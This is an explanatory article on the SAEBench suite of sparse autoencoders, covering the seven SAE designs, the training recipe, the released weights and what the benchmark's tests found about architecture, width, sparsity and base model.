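# The SAEBench suite of sparse autoencoders as shared baselines

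## Sparse autoencoders and the problem of comparing them before SAEBench

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model to break that activity into parts that a person can interpret. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) introduces eight tests for SAEs and provides more than 200 trained SAEs of seven designs, which other researchers can use as baselines for their own designs.

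Each layer of a language model produces a vector of numbers, called the activation, for every token (a word or part of one) in the text. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, this vector has 2,304 entries. Reading it one neuron at a time mostly fails because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. But many concepts seem to correspond to directions in activation space, and a single activation often looks like a sum of a few such directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds candidate directions without anyone naming the concepts in advance. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) mentions fixing hallucinations, debugging unexpected behaviour and preventing deception by autonomous AI agents as hoped-for uses.

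The basic design consists of an encoder and a decoder:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\,x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D\,h + b_D$$

Here $x$ is the activation, a vector of $n$ numbers. The encoder matrix $W_E$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, and the encoder bias $b_E$ has $m$ entries. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The result, $h$, has one entry for each of the SAE's $m$ hidden units, or latents, and most of these entries are zero on any given token. The SAE's width, $m$, is larger than $n$, often many times larger. The decoder matrix $W_D$ has $n$ rows and $m$ columns, and the decoder bias $b_D$ has $n$ entries. Column $j$ of $W_D$, written $d_j$ below, is the direction that belongs to latent $j$. To produce $\hat{x}$, the reconstruction of $x$, the decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its latent's entry in $h$, and then adds $b_D$.

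Training adjusts the two matrices and the two biases to lower the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|h\|_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the entries of $h$ (the L1 norm) multiplied by the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$, which the researcher chooses. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Training could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or which latents are active, by halving every entry of $h$ and doubling every decoder column. Early recipes prevented this by holding each column at length one.

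### L0, loss recovered and two defects

Researchers want to keep the number of active latents small. They measure this with L0, the number of non-zero entries in $h$, averaged over tokens. A lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Because L0 changes in whole steps, gradient descent has no slope to follow, so the basic loss uses the L1 norm instead.

For the quality of the reconstruction the usual measure is loss recovered. The researcher replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction while the language model runs, and checks how well the model still predicts the next token:

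$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^{*} - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary cross-entropy loss (its average prediction error), $H^{*}$ is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace the activation. A score of 1 means the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged, and a score of 0 means it is no better than zeros. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that even a poor reconstruction scores high, because zeroing the activation damages the model so badly. Their largest SAE, with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4, recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 with that reconstruction inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

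Some latents stop activating during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it had not fired in 10 million tokens, and found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they took no steps to prevent it. Two SAEs of the same width can therefore differ considerably in how many active latents they have.

Feature absorption is harder to spot. In their post announcing the beta version of SAEBench, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) give the example of an SAE with one latent for tokens that start with S and another for the token "short". Both should fire on "short". But because "short" always starts with S, the "short" latent can include the "starts with S" direction in its own, and the general latent need not fire. This gives an equally good reconstruction with one fewer active latent, so training favours it. The "starts with S" latent may then fire on 95% of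 the tokens that start with S and miss an arbitrary 5%.

Absorption happens in practice. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs of several widths on a small language model trained on children's stories. With 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate latent fired on that name instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, used a task about first letters to measure absorption in the Gemma Scope SAEs and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Loss recovered does not reveal absorption, and absorption lowers L0, which counts as an improvement.

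### The seven designs

The suite's plain ReLU SAE follows the recipe in the April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. The recipe multiplies each latent's activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder column, so the penalty becomes $\lambda \sum_j h_j \|d_j\|_2$. Training then can't lower the penalty just by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder columns, so the column lengths don't have to be fixed. At large widths, Anthropic's earlier recipe had often produced many dead or nearly identical latents; with the new one, fewer than 1% were dead. The team said it had worked only on lowering the loss, which was not its ultimate objective.

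This design keeps the L1 penalty, which causes a bias known as shrinkage. If an activation is exactly $a$ times the unit direction of a single latent, the loss is $(a-h)^2 + \lambda h$, which is minimized at $h = a - \lambda/2$ (for $a$ above $\lambda/2$). The correct latent is active, but its value $h$ is too low. Four of the other designs were originally developed to avoid this bias.

An SAE's encoder determines which latents are active and how strongly, but only the selection of active latents needs a sparsity penalty. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues therefore introduced gated SAEs in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. These split the encoder into a gating path with an L1 penalty and a magnitude path without one. An extra loss term trains the gating path to produce a usable reconstruction by itself, so that it learns to detect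 the right latents. Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as ReLU SAEs for comparable fidelity, though raters in a blinded study found the two kinds similarly interpretable.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes **p-anneal**, which keeps the ReLU architecture but changes the penalty during training. The penalty is $\lambda \sum_j h_j^{\,p}$, where $p$ starts at 1 (the L1 norm) and falls to 0.2. At $p = 1$, an activation of 4 adds sixteen times as much to the sum as an activation of 0.25. At $p = 0.2$, the two add about 1.3 and 0.8, so the penalty comes close to counting active latents. $p$ starts at 1 because training that begins with a low $p$ tends to get stuck in poor solutions.

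The TopK activation function keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty, so it avoids the shrinkage that such a penalty causes, and researchers can set L0 directly instead of tuning $\lambda$ to reach it. To limit the number of dead latents, Gao and colleagues added an auxiliary loss that trains them to model the remaining reconstruction error.

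A latent's input is sometimes slightly above zero even though its concept is absent. A ReLU encoder can either let these false positives through or lower the bias, which makes it underestimate the real activations. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) addresses this with **JumpReLU**, which gives each latent its own threshold $\theta$, setting inputs below it to zero and passing inputs above it unchanged. The loss penalises L0 directly. Because a step function has no useful slope at the threshold, training estimates the slope from inputs close to $\theta$. The drawback is that L0 depends on $\lambda$ again, so reaching a target L0 takes trial and error.

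**BatchTopK.** TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, even when there is little to represent. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) instead kept the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ tokens. Tokens still use $k$ latents on average, but in their tests some used only one and others more than 80. After training, one fixed threshold replaces the batch rule. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the resulting network as a JumpReLU SAE with a shared threshold.

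**Matryoshka BatchTopK** addresses absorption by changing what the latents must reconstruct. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda posted in December 2024, the first 2,304 latents must reconstruct the activation alone, then the first 4,608, and so on up to all 36,864. The loss is the sum of the five reconstruction errors. If a general latent in the first group failed to fire on "short", the smallest reconstruction would be wrong there, and a specific latent in a later group could not repair it. Noa Nabeshima had independently published the same idea under the same name a week earlier.

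### Comparison in late 2024

Nobody has a list of the concepts that a language model uses, so researchers cannot check an SAE against one. Karvonen and colleagues had therefore turned to models of chess and Othello, where "there is a knight on f3" is either true or false. For ordinary language models, Lieberum and colleagues wrote that the field had no consensus on a reliable measure of quality. Researchers mostly relied on the sparsity-fidelity trade-off. They trained each design at several sparsity levels, plotted loss recovered or a similar measure against L0, and preferred the design with the better curve.

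But a better curve need not mean a better SAE. Karvonen and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could reconstruct perfectly and still explain nothing. It would have a separate latent for every possible activation, like a lookup table, and would not show what any two activations have in common. Gao and colleagues had made the same point in June 2024. No real SAE is infinitely wide, but absorption is a small step in the same direction, because it gives a special case its own latent so that one fewer latent has to be active. A gain on the curve could therefore come from better directions or from more absorption, and a reader cannot tell which from the curve alone.

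Even if the published curves were accurate, readers could not use them to rank the sparse autoencoder designs, because each design was first tested on different models and compared with different designs.

| Design | Language models in the original tests | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (April 2024) | Small transformers with one and four layers | Anthropic's earlier recipe |
| Gated | A one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B | ReLU |
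| TopK | GPT-2 small, GPT-4 family | ReLU, Gated, ProLU (a design outside the suite) |
| JumpReLU | Gemma 2 9B | Gated, TopK |
| P-anneal | Chess and Othello models | ReLU, Gated |
| BatchTopK | GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B | TopK, JumpReLU |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK |

Even when studies used the same model, their set-ups differed. The TopK and BatchTopK experiments both used layer 8 of GPT-2 small, but one used text sequences of 64 tokens and the other used sequences of up to 128. Researchers also disagreed on what to hold equal. The Gated study gave its ReLU baselines 50% more latents to equalise training compute, whereas Gao and colleagues compared designs at the same width. Bussmann and colleagues objected that the JumpReLU evaluation had compared SAEs with significantly different sparsity (L0). L0 can also change for reasons unrelated to the design. Anthropic reported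 cases in which training twice as long with half as many latents changed the reconstruction error by less than 1% but cut L0 by 30%.

Gemma Scope is a public collection from Google DeepMind of more than 2,000 SAEs, counting every sparsity level, and covers all layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma 2 9B. A researcher with a new design for Gemma-2-2B could download a Gemma Scope SAE of similar width and run the same measurements on both, but differences in how the two were trained could also affect the results. Lieberum and colleagues trained their SAEs with about 16,000 latents on 4 billion tokens, those with a million latents on 16 billion and the rest on 8 billion. They used text from the distribution that Google had used to pretrain the first Gemma models, in sequences of 1,024 tokens. The first Matryoshka SAE, by contrast, was trained on 500 million tokens from The Pile, an open text collection.

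In their December 2024 post, Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged that comparing their SAEs with Gemma Scope was "not apples to apples", partly because the two differed in dataset, number of training tokens and context length (the length of the training sequences). The 2025 suite uses the same context length as Gemma Scope, 1,024 tokens, but the dataset and number of training tokens still differ. Readers cannot correct for these differences just by looking at the scores. According to the same post, longer training raises interpretability scores but worsens absorption. Gemma Scope was trained on more tokens, which would help it on one test and hurt it on the other, by amounts that nobody had measured for a new design.

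All of Gemma Scope's SAEs use the JumpReLU design, so comparing them with one another cannot show how architecture affects scores. To attribute a difference in score to architecture, a researcher also had to train the rival designs on the same model and the same text. Such training is expensive, which is the reason Lieberum and colleagues gave for releasing their collection to people outside industry.

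## What was trained and released, from the December 2024 beta to the 2025 suite

### The beta suite and a result that reversed

Karvonen and colleagues announced the SAEBench beta on 10 December 2024, along with more than 200 SAEs. They had trained only two designs on Gemma-2-2B, ReLU and TopK, at widths of 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 latents (4k, 16k and 65k below). Folder names in a results archive on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, suggest there were also four older sets of SAEs on Pythia-70M, a much smaller open model. These used the ReLU, TopK, Gated and p-anneal designs and a context length of 128 tokens.

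In the December post, Karvonen and colleagues reported that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had significantly worse feature absorption than ReLU SAEs, especially at low L0. They presented this as an unintended consequence of the field's pursuit of a better sparsity-fidelity trade-off, and as a reason to test SAEs in several ways. Three months later they withdrew the finding. They had retrained the ReLU SAEs with Anthropic's April 2024 recipe instead of its 2023 recipe, and these had the highest absorption of all the designs.

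Karvonen and colleagues attributed this to dead latents, which the December post had already reported were common in the ReLU SAEs. The explanation makes sense, because a 65k SAE in which most latents are dead is in effect a much narrower SAE, and narrower SAEs show less absorption. But they said only that they believed this "after some inspection", and their update gives no count of dead latents.

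The absorption metric had also changed. Both versions use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, to find the direction that marks tokens starting with a given letter, and then identify the SAE's main latents for that letter. In the December version, a token counted as absorption only if the main latents missed the letter and a single other latent supplied at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe direction. That latent also needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the probe.

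For the 2025 paper, Karvonen and colleagues replaced this yes-or-no test with a fraction:

$$\text{absorption} = \frac{A}{A + M}$$

Here $M$ is what the main latents contribute along the probe direction, and $A$ is what the other latents contribute. The score is zero if the main latents account for the whole component. SAEBench lowered the 40% threshold to 0 and the cosine threshold to −1, the lowest possible value, so any other active latent with a positive contribution now counts. Suppose the activation's component along the "starts with S" direction is 10, the main latent supplies 6 and four other latents supply 1 each. The old metric finds no absorption, because none of those four reaches the 40% threshold. The new one gives 4/10, or 0.4. SAEBench made the change because manual inspection had found partial and shared absorption that the old metric missed.

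This change could have contributed to the reversal if ReLU SAEs spread a letter over more latents than TopK SAEs do. Scoring the beta SAEs with the new metric, or the retrained ones with the old, would test this, but the March update reports neither comparison and does not mention the metric when it explains the reversal. Dead latents are still the more likely cause, since the SAEBench team already knew about them and changed the training recipe to remove them, but their share of the effect is unknown. Whatever the cause, absorption scores from the two releases are not comparable.

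### The grid of the 2025 suite

The 2025 suite covers all seven designs. Karvonen and colleagues trained each design at every combination of three widths (4k, 16k and 65k) and six target values of L0 (20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640). They used activations from two models, at layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, taken from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. This gives 7 × 3 × 6 × 2 = 252 SAEs, though Karvonen and colleagues describe the total only as "over 200". Because there is only one SAE for each combination of settings, the suite alone cannot show how much scores vary between training seeds.

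The TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK SAEs meet their L0 targets automatically, but for the other four designs the researcher can only choose $\lambda$. Training then settles where lowering the penalty further would raise the reconstruction error by more. That point depends on the design, the width and the model, so a value of $\lambda$ that gives an L0 of 80 at 4k may give a very different L0 at 65k. Karvonen and colleagues warn that these SAEs may miss their targets, and report L0 values up to about 1,000, well above the highest target. Two SAEs with the same nominal target may therefore differ in sparsity, so a fair comparison has to use each one's actual L0.

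For ReLU and TopK on Gemma-2-2B, the release also includes checkpoints, which are copies of an SAE saved partway through training, so researchers can follow how scores develop. The paper evaluates only 16k checkpoints, at 0, 5, 15, 50, 150 and 500 million tokens. The March update lists released checkpoints at both 16k and 65k, as does the project's README on the *SAE Bench* page of PyPI, the public index of Python packages.

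### The training recipe

Every SAE in the grid went through the same training, with these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Text | 500 million tokens of The Pile, in identical order |
| Context length | 1,024 tokens |
| Batch size | 2,048 activations |
| Buffer | 250,000 activations, refilled when half empty |
| Learning rate | $3 \times 10^{-4}$, with a warm-up over 1,000 steps and a decay to 0 over the last 20% of training |
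| Sparsity penalty | Warm-up from 0 over 5,000 steps |

All the designs train on the same data in the same order, so none can score higher by having seen more helpful text. Neighbouring tokens in a document have related activations, so a batch taken straight from one passage would be repetitive. To avoid this, the training code draws each batch at random from a buffer that holds the activations of roughly 244 full-length sequences.

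A shared learning rate means no design can score higher just because its developers tuned it more, but the rate may still suit some designs better than others. If Gated SAEs, for example, would do better at another rate, the suite's results understate their performance.

Before training, Karvonen and colleagues divided each set of activations by an estimated constant $c$ to give them a mean squared length of one. This lets the same hyperparameters work across layers and models. Without it, the effect of a given $\lambda$ would depend on the scale of the activations. If they were ten times as large, the squared reconstruction error would grow a hundredfold but the L1 penalty only tenfold, so the penalty would have a tenth of the relative weight.

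The authors then folded $c$ into the weights so that users can feed in ordinary activations. For a ReLU SAE, one way to do this is to multiply both biases by $c$:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\,x + c\,b_E) = c\;\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(W_E\,\frac{x}{c} + b_E\right)$$

The latents are $c$ times as large as in training. Scaling the decoder bias by the same factor makes the reconstruction $c$ times as large too, which returns it to the scale of the original activation.

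At the start of training, the decoder is the transpose of the encoder, so each latent writes the same direction it reads. Training can then change the two matrices independently. Karvonen and colleagues found this initialization important for avoiding dead latents. Because dead latents probably affected the beta results, it may be the most important control for comparing designs.

The recipe trains every width on the same number of tokens, but not with the same amount of computation. A 4k SAE on Gemma-2-2B has about 19 million weights in its two matrices, and a 65k SAE has about 302 million, so the wider one takes about 16 times as much computation per token, leaving aside running Gemma itself. But at an L0 of 80, an average latent fires only about 610,000 times during training in the 65k SAE, compared with about 9.8 million times in the 4k SAE. SAEBench cautions that larger SAEs may warrant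 longer training. If a design scores worse at 65k than at 4k, undertraining is one possible reason. Comparisons between designs at the same width largely avoid this problem.

### Where to find the SAEs, scores and code

The weights of the 2025 suite are on Hugging Face in six repositories, one for each combination of model and width. The README on PyPI links to these repositories, the stored scores and scripts that reproduce the training deterministically. The stored scores include a baseline from principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that rotates the activations onto new axes. Karvonen and colleagues fitted it to 200 million activations and treated each axis as a latent. For Gemma-2-2B this gives 2,304 latents, nearly all active on every token, so the reconstruction is perfect but not sparse.

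The training code is part of dictionary_learning, an open library by Samuel Marks, Adam Karvonen and Aaron Mueller. According to a copy of its README (Ecosyste.ms, *dictionary_learning*), the library has a separate trainer for each design, and a companion demonstration trains and evaluates two SAEs in about 30 minutes.

SAEBench is still changing. Its current version includes a second form of sparse probing (a test of whether a few latents are enough to detect a labelled concept) that was not in the paper. The maintainers keep the paper's exact set-up in a branch called stable_paper_version, with every software dependency fixed.

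The beta SAEs remain available under Can Rager's Hugging Face account, though Rager later deleted the layer 5 checkpoints from the 65k repository, *saebench_gemma-2-2b_width-2pow16_date-1109*. In that name, "2pow16" is the width, 65,536, and "1109" is the date tag that identifies all the beta's Gemma sets. The name is worth checking because later work does not always make an SAE's origin obvious. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), for example, lists "SAEBench" and "CanRager" as separate families of SAEs.

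Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, has two separate services. One is a browser of evaluation results, where users can plot SAEBench scores against each other. It lists the two suites separately as "SAEBench – Dec 24" and "SAEBench – Jan 25". The other service has pages on individual latents, which show the text that activates them.

An SAE can have browsable latents without SAEBench results, or the reverse. Neuronpedia's *pythia-70m-deduped · 1-res-sm* page offers 32,768 latents to browse but has no SAEBench results. Gemma Scope's 16k SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B has both. The SAEBench suite has scores, but Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b* page does not list it among the releases with browsable latents. That page lists "A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs", a different set that David Chanin, one of SAEBench's authors, released in April 2025. To see what activates a latent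 in one of the suite's Gemma SAEs, a researcher has to download the weights and collect examples. The *gemma-2-2b* page does not cover SAEs for Pythia-160M.

### Testing a new design against the baselines

To test whether a new SAE design beats the existing ones, a researcher first writes a trainer for it in dictionary_learning. The trainer is a single file of about 350 lines, by Karvonen's estimate. They then use the suite's scripts to train six SAEs with 16k latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, one for each L0 target.

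Karvonen estimates that training six such SAEs on 200 million tokens costs about $1.20, or takes six hours on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. This includes running Gemma to produce the activations, which can be saved to make further runs cheaper. In a comment on the beta announcement, Karvonen judged this scale large enough to validate ideas such as BatchTopK or the Matryoshka SAE.

A first trial can stop there, but a run meant for comparison with the stored scores needs 500 million tokens, the same as the baselines. If time and cost grow in proportion to tokens, that takes about 15 hours and $3. The baselines' 150-million-token checkpoints were saved before the learning rate began to fall at 400 million tokens, so they aren't a fair comparison for a short run that has completed its learning-rate decay.

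Running the tests takes about as long as the training. The README on PyPI gives 115 minutes per SAE on the same card, plus 177 minutes of setup that all six SAEs can share, for a total of about 14 and a half hours. The paper's estimates are lower. Its table adds up to 110 minutes per SAE, while the text beside it gives 65. The text apparently leaves out RAVEL, a test of whether an intervention can change one fact about an entity and leave the others alone, since the table allots 45 minutes to it.

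Some settings have to match those of the stored runs. The maintainers advise using the same batch size for every SAE in a comparison, because batch size can slightly alter some results. The interpretability test needs an OpenAI account because it uses GPT-4o mini as a judge. Using a different judge could by itself shift the scores.

The researcher now has six new points to plot on each test against 42 stored ones, six for each of the seven designs at this width and on this model. Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing SAEs across L0 values from 20 to 200, a range that includes four of the suite's six targets. One reason is that a lead at several sparsity levels is less likely to be noise than a lead at one. The other is that many scores depend strongly on L0.

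That could mislead if, for example, the new design has a penalty and an SAE meant to have an L0 of 80 ends up at 130. On a test where scores rise with L0, it might score 0.75. If the stored BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 80 scores 0.70, the new design appears to win by 0.05. But if the BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 160 scores 0.78, a straight line between the two BatchTopK points also gives 0.75 at an L0 of 130, so the apparent gain comes entirely from the extra active latents.

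## What the suite's first comparisons found in 2025

No design came first on every test. Karvonen and colleagues based their main conclusions on the 65k SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, because the designs differed more clearly at that width than at 4k or 16k. Their paper shows most scores only as plotted points, so its claims about designs are mainly rankings.

### Architecture

BatchTopK scored highest on loss recovered at L0 values below 100, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-anneal and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, the first five scored nearly the same, while p-anneal and ReLU still scored lower. Matryoshka would have seemed worse than BatchTopK, the design it extends, if judged only by the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity.

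On absorption, Matryoshka did best and ReLU worst. Matryoshka's absorption result is consistent with its result on loss recovered. Absorption lets an SAE use fewer active latents, and a Matryoshka SAE loses much of that benefit, so at the same L0 it has fewer latents left for everything else. The two tests also ranked p-anneal and Gated differently, with p-anneal consistently ahead on absorption and Gated ahead on loss recovered.

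**Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** tests whether an SAE has separate latents for an unwanted cue. Karvonen and colleagues take short biographies of male professors and female nurses and train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart, so it learns gender along with profession. A second probe, trained to predict gender, identifies the latents that matter most for gender. The researchers set the top 20 to zero and test the classifier on a balanced set with men and women in both professions. The score is

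$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}}}{a_{\text{direct}} - a_{\text{before}}}$$

where $a_{\text{before}}$ and $a_{\text{after}}$ are the biased classifier's accuracy with and without the gender latents, and $a_{\text{direct}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on profession directly. If accuracy rises from 62% to 71% and the directly trained classifier reaches 92%, the score is 0.3. The test uses four pairs of professions and four pairs of Amazon product categories, where the unwanted cue is whether the review is positive.

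Matryoshka had the best SCR scores at ordinary sparsities. Karvonen and colleagues report that it beat other designs by 30 to 40% on tests such as SCR and absorption, but they don't say whether they mean percentage points or relative gains. The difference matters for absorption because they plot one minus the absorption score. If that number rises from 0.6 to 0.8, it has gained 20 percentage points, or a third, while absorption itself has halved from 0.4 to 0.2.

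**Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** applies the same idea to several classes at once, such as accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. The researchers train one probe for each class, set the latents most relevant to class $i$ to zero, and measure how much accuracy the probe for class $j$ loses:

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \underset{i=j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \underset{i\neq j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

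$A_j$ is the probe's original accuracy and $A_{i,j}$ is its accuracy without the latents for class $i$. If removing a class's latents lowers the accuracy of that class's probe by 15 percentage points on average and that of the other probes by 1 point, the score is 0.14. Karvonen and colleagues print both differences with the opposite sign, which would make this score −0.14, but they treat higher scores as better.

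SCR and TPP both set latents to zero instead of forcing them to extreme values. Forcing a few latents can change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many others, but zeroing removes a concept completely only if the researchers have found all of its latents. Matryoshka led on TPP too, though *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) found both SCR and TPP unreliable.

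**RAVEL** tests how editing an SAE's latents changes the language model's output. The researchers run the SAE on "Paris" and "Tokyo" and train a mask that selects which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. They then put the altered reconstruction back into Gemma. Ideally, Gemma now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages how often the chosen attribute changes (cause) and how often the others stay the same (isolation). SAEBench uses cities (country, continent and language) and Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender). Matryoshka scored highest for L0 values between 40 and 200.

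**Sparse probing** measures how well a few latents predict a labelled concept, such as the language of a document. It uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. For each task, the suite averages every latent's activation over each text, picks the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples, and trains a linear classifier on those latents alone. With $k = 1$, a high score means a single latent nearly matches the concept.

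The paper counts sparse probing among the five tests that Matryoshka wins, but in their March 2025 update Karvonen and colleagues call Matryoshka only "near best" on it. Scores on this test fall within a narrow range, so the lead is weak evidence either way. Above an L0 of 200, ReLU, the oldest design, gave the best single-latent scores. The paper does not explain why, although ReLU came first on no other test.

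The remaining two tests did little to separate the designs. For **automated interpretability**, GPT-4o mini reads text that activates a latent and writes a description of it. A judge model then uses the description to predict which of 14 new passages activate the latent. Two of these passages are among the strongest activations, two are sampled with a preference for strong activations, and ten are random. If none of the random passages activates the latent, a judge that always answers "no" is right on 10 of 14, or 71%, so an uninformative description can score well. The test samples 1,000 latents and skips dead ones, so dead latents don't lower an SAE's score. *CE-Bench* (2025) introduces another interpretability test and reports close agreement with SAEBench. It ranks TopK and p-anneal highest among six of the designs at 65k, but leaves out Matryoshka.

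**Unlearning** tests whether an SAE can help remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model while leaving other knowledge intact. The researchers find latents that fire often on biology papers and rarely on Wikipedia text, and set them to negative values whenever they activate. They try 16 combinations of settings and keep those with at least 99% accuracy on unrelated questions that Gemma-2-2B originally answered correctly. Of these, the combination with the lowest accuracy on the biology questions determines the final score. ReLU performed about as well as the newer designs. But Gemma-2-2B had enough knowledge to be worth testing on only one of the existing unlearning datasets, so this result covers only biology.

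By the paper's count, Matryoshka led on five of the eight tests: absorption, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and sparse probing. These five results are not fully independent, because SCR and TPP draw all their texts from two datasets that sparse probing also uses. The lead also depended on sparsity, and Matryoshka was often no better than the other SAEs above an L0 of 200.

According to the March update, differences among the other newer designs (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and p-anneal) were often hard to see. All five beat ReLU on absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. Their developers had competed mainly on reconstruction, but a higher rank on reconstruction did little to predict better results on the other tests.

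### Width

Karvonen and colleagues measured the effect of width by averaging each design's scores over L0 values from 40 to 200 and comparing the averages at widths of 4k, 16k and 65k. Scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved with width for every design. Absorption worsened for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR worsened for most designs but generally improved for Matryoshka.

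Their explanation is feature splitting, in which one latent for a broad concept tends to give way to several latents for narrower ones as an SAE gets wider. A latent for female words might become separate latents for pronouns, first names and family roles. Each new latent may be easier to describe, which would raise the interpretability score, but someone who wants to remove gender from a classifier has to find all of them. Matryoshka's nested groups preserve broad latents even when the whole SAE is wide.

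Wider SAEs might instead score worse because SCR removes the same number of latents at every width, which changes a smaller share of a wider SAE. Twenty latents are about 0.5% of a 4k SAE but 0.03% of a 65k SAE. Karvonen and colleagues tested this explanation by removing 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 or 500 latents and measuring how SCR changed between 16k and 65k SAEs. Most designs other than Matryoshka still got worse with width, and the team took this as evidence for splitting or absorption.

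The test is weaker than it looks because the researchers removed the same number of latents from both SAEs at every setting, so the share removed was always four times smaller in the wider one. A direct control would compare removing 5 latents at 16k with removing 20 at 65k. The larger settings are still informative, because if a concept occupies a few dozen latents, removing 500 should cover it at either width. The two explanations also overlap, since a fixed number of latents becomes too small in a wider SAE only if the concept has spread over more of them.

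The ReLU results are a bigger problem for the splitting account. In the chart caption for this test, Karvonen and colleagues write that both ReLU and Matryoshka improved with width, although ReLU had the lowest SCR scores and Matryoshka the highest. In the main text, however, they describe Matryoshka as the only architecture that improves on disentanglement with scale. The two statements rest on different comparisons. The one in the main text starts from 4k and averages over a limited range of L0, while the one in the caption covers only the step from 16k to 65k. Even so, ReLU has no nested groups to protect its broad latents, so it should have got worse if splitting alone decided how SCR changes with width.

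Undertraining of the wider SAEs could also contribute, but results for Gemma Scope make it less likely to be the full explanation. Gemma Scope's 65k SAEs were trained on 16 times as many tokens as the suite's, and Karvonen and colleagues found the same pattern across its widths from 16k to 1 million. Reconstruction and interpretability improved as width increased, while absorption, SCR and TPP got worse. This is only weak evidence about absorption, since longer training makes absorption worse anyway.

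### Sparsity

The best L0 differs between tests. SAEs with a low L0, which are sparser, often do better on automated interpretability. A higher L0 improves reconstruction and scores on RAVEL and TPP, and it reduces absorption. Scores on sparse probing and SCR sometimes peak at intermediate L0 values.

TPP and RAVEL scores were best above an L0 of 400, well outside the range of 20 to 200 that most researchers use. Karvonen and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that a very sparse SAE has to pack several concepts into each active latent, so that changing one concept disturbs the others. That would explain the TPP and RAVEL results, but such packing should also lower scores on SCR, which is closely related to TPP and does not favor a high L0.

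The SAEBench paper recommends an L0 of 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise. This range is a judgement based on all the curves, because the paper doesn't combine the tests into one score. Their scales and noise levels differ, and any weighting would be arbitrary. Someone who needs only one of the abilities tested may do better outside the range. For example, a researcher who wants latents that people can read might go lower, and one who wants to edit facts might go higher.

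### Training time

On many tests, the 16k ReLU and TopK SAEs for Gemma-2-2B reached most of their final performance by 50 million tokens, a tenth of the full run, and then improved slowly. This supports using short runs to screen new designs.

The checkpoint results are a less reliable guide to when training should stop. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a small gain in score may reflect a large gain in quality. The learning rate also decays entirely within the last interval, from 150 to 500 million tokens, so the checkpoints cannot show how much of the late improvement came from extra data.

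### Base model and layer

Matryoshka's advantage on SCR does not appear on Pythia-160M. Reconstruction results are similar on both models, but the patterns in sparse probing, absorption, SCR and TPP differ substantially.

Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model. Their tests rely on the model representing spelling, professions and demographic traits well, and Pythia-160M may not. An SAE cannot isolate a concept that the activations barely contain. This explanation is plausible, and one way to check it is to compare ordinary linear probes on the two models. But the models differ in other ways that could matter. Pythia-160M's activations have only 768 entries, so a 65k SAE has about 85 latents per entry, compared with 28 on Gemma-2-2B. Results from only two models cannot separate these causes, and they give no direct evidence about how Matryoshka's lead would change on a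 model much larger than Gemma-2-2B.

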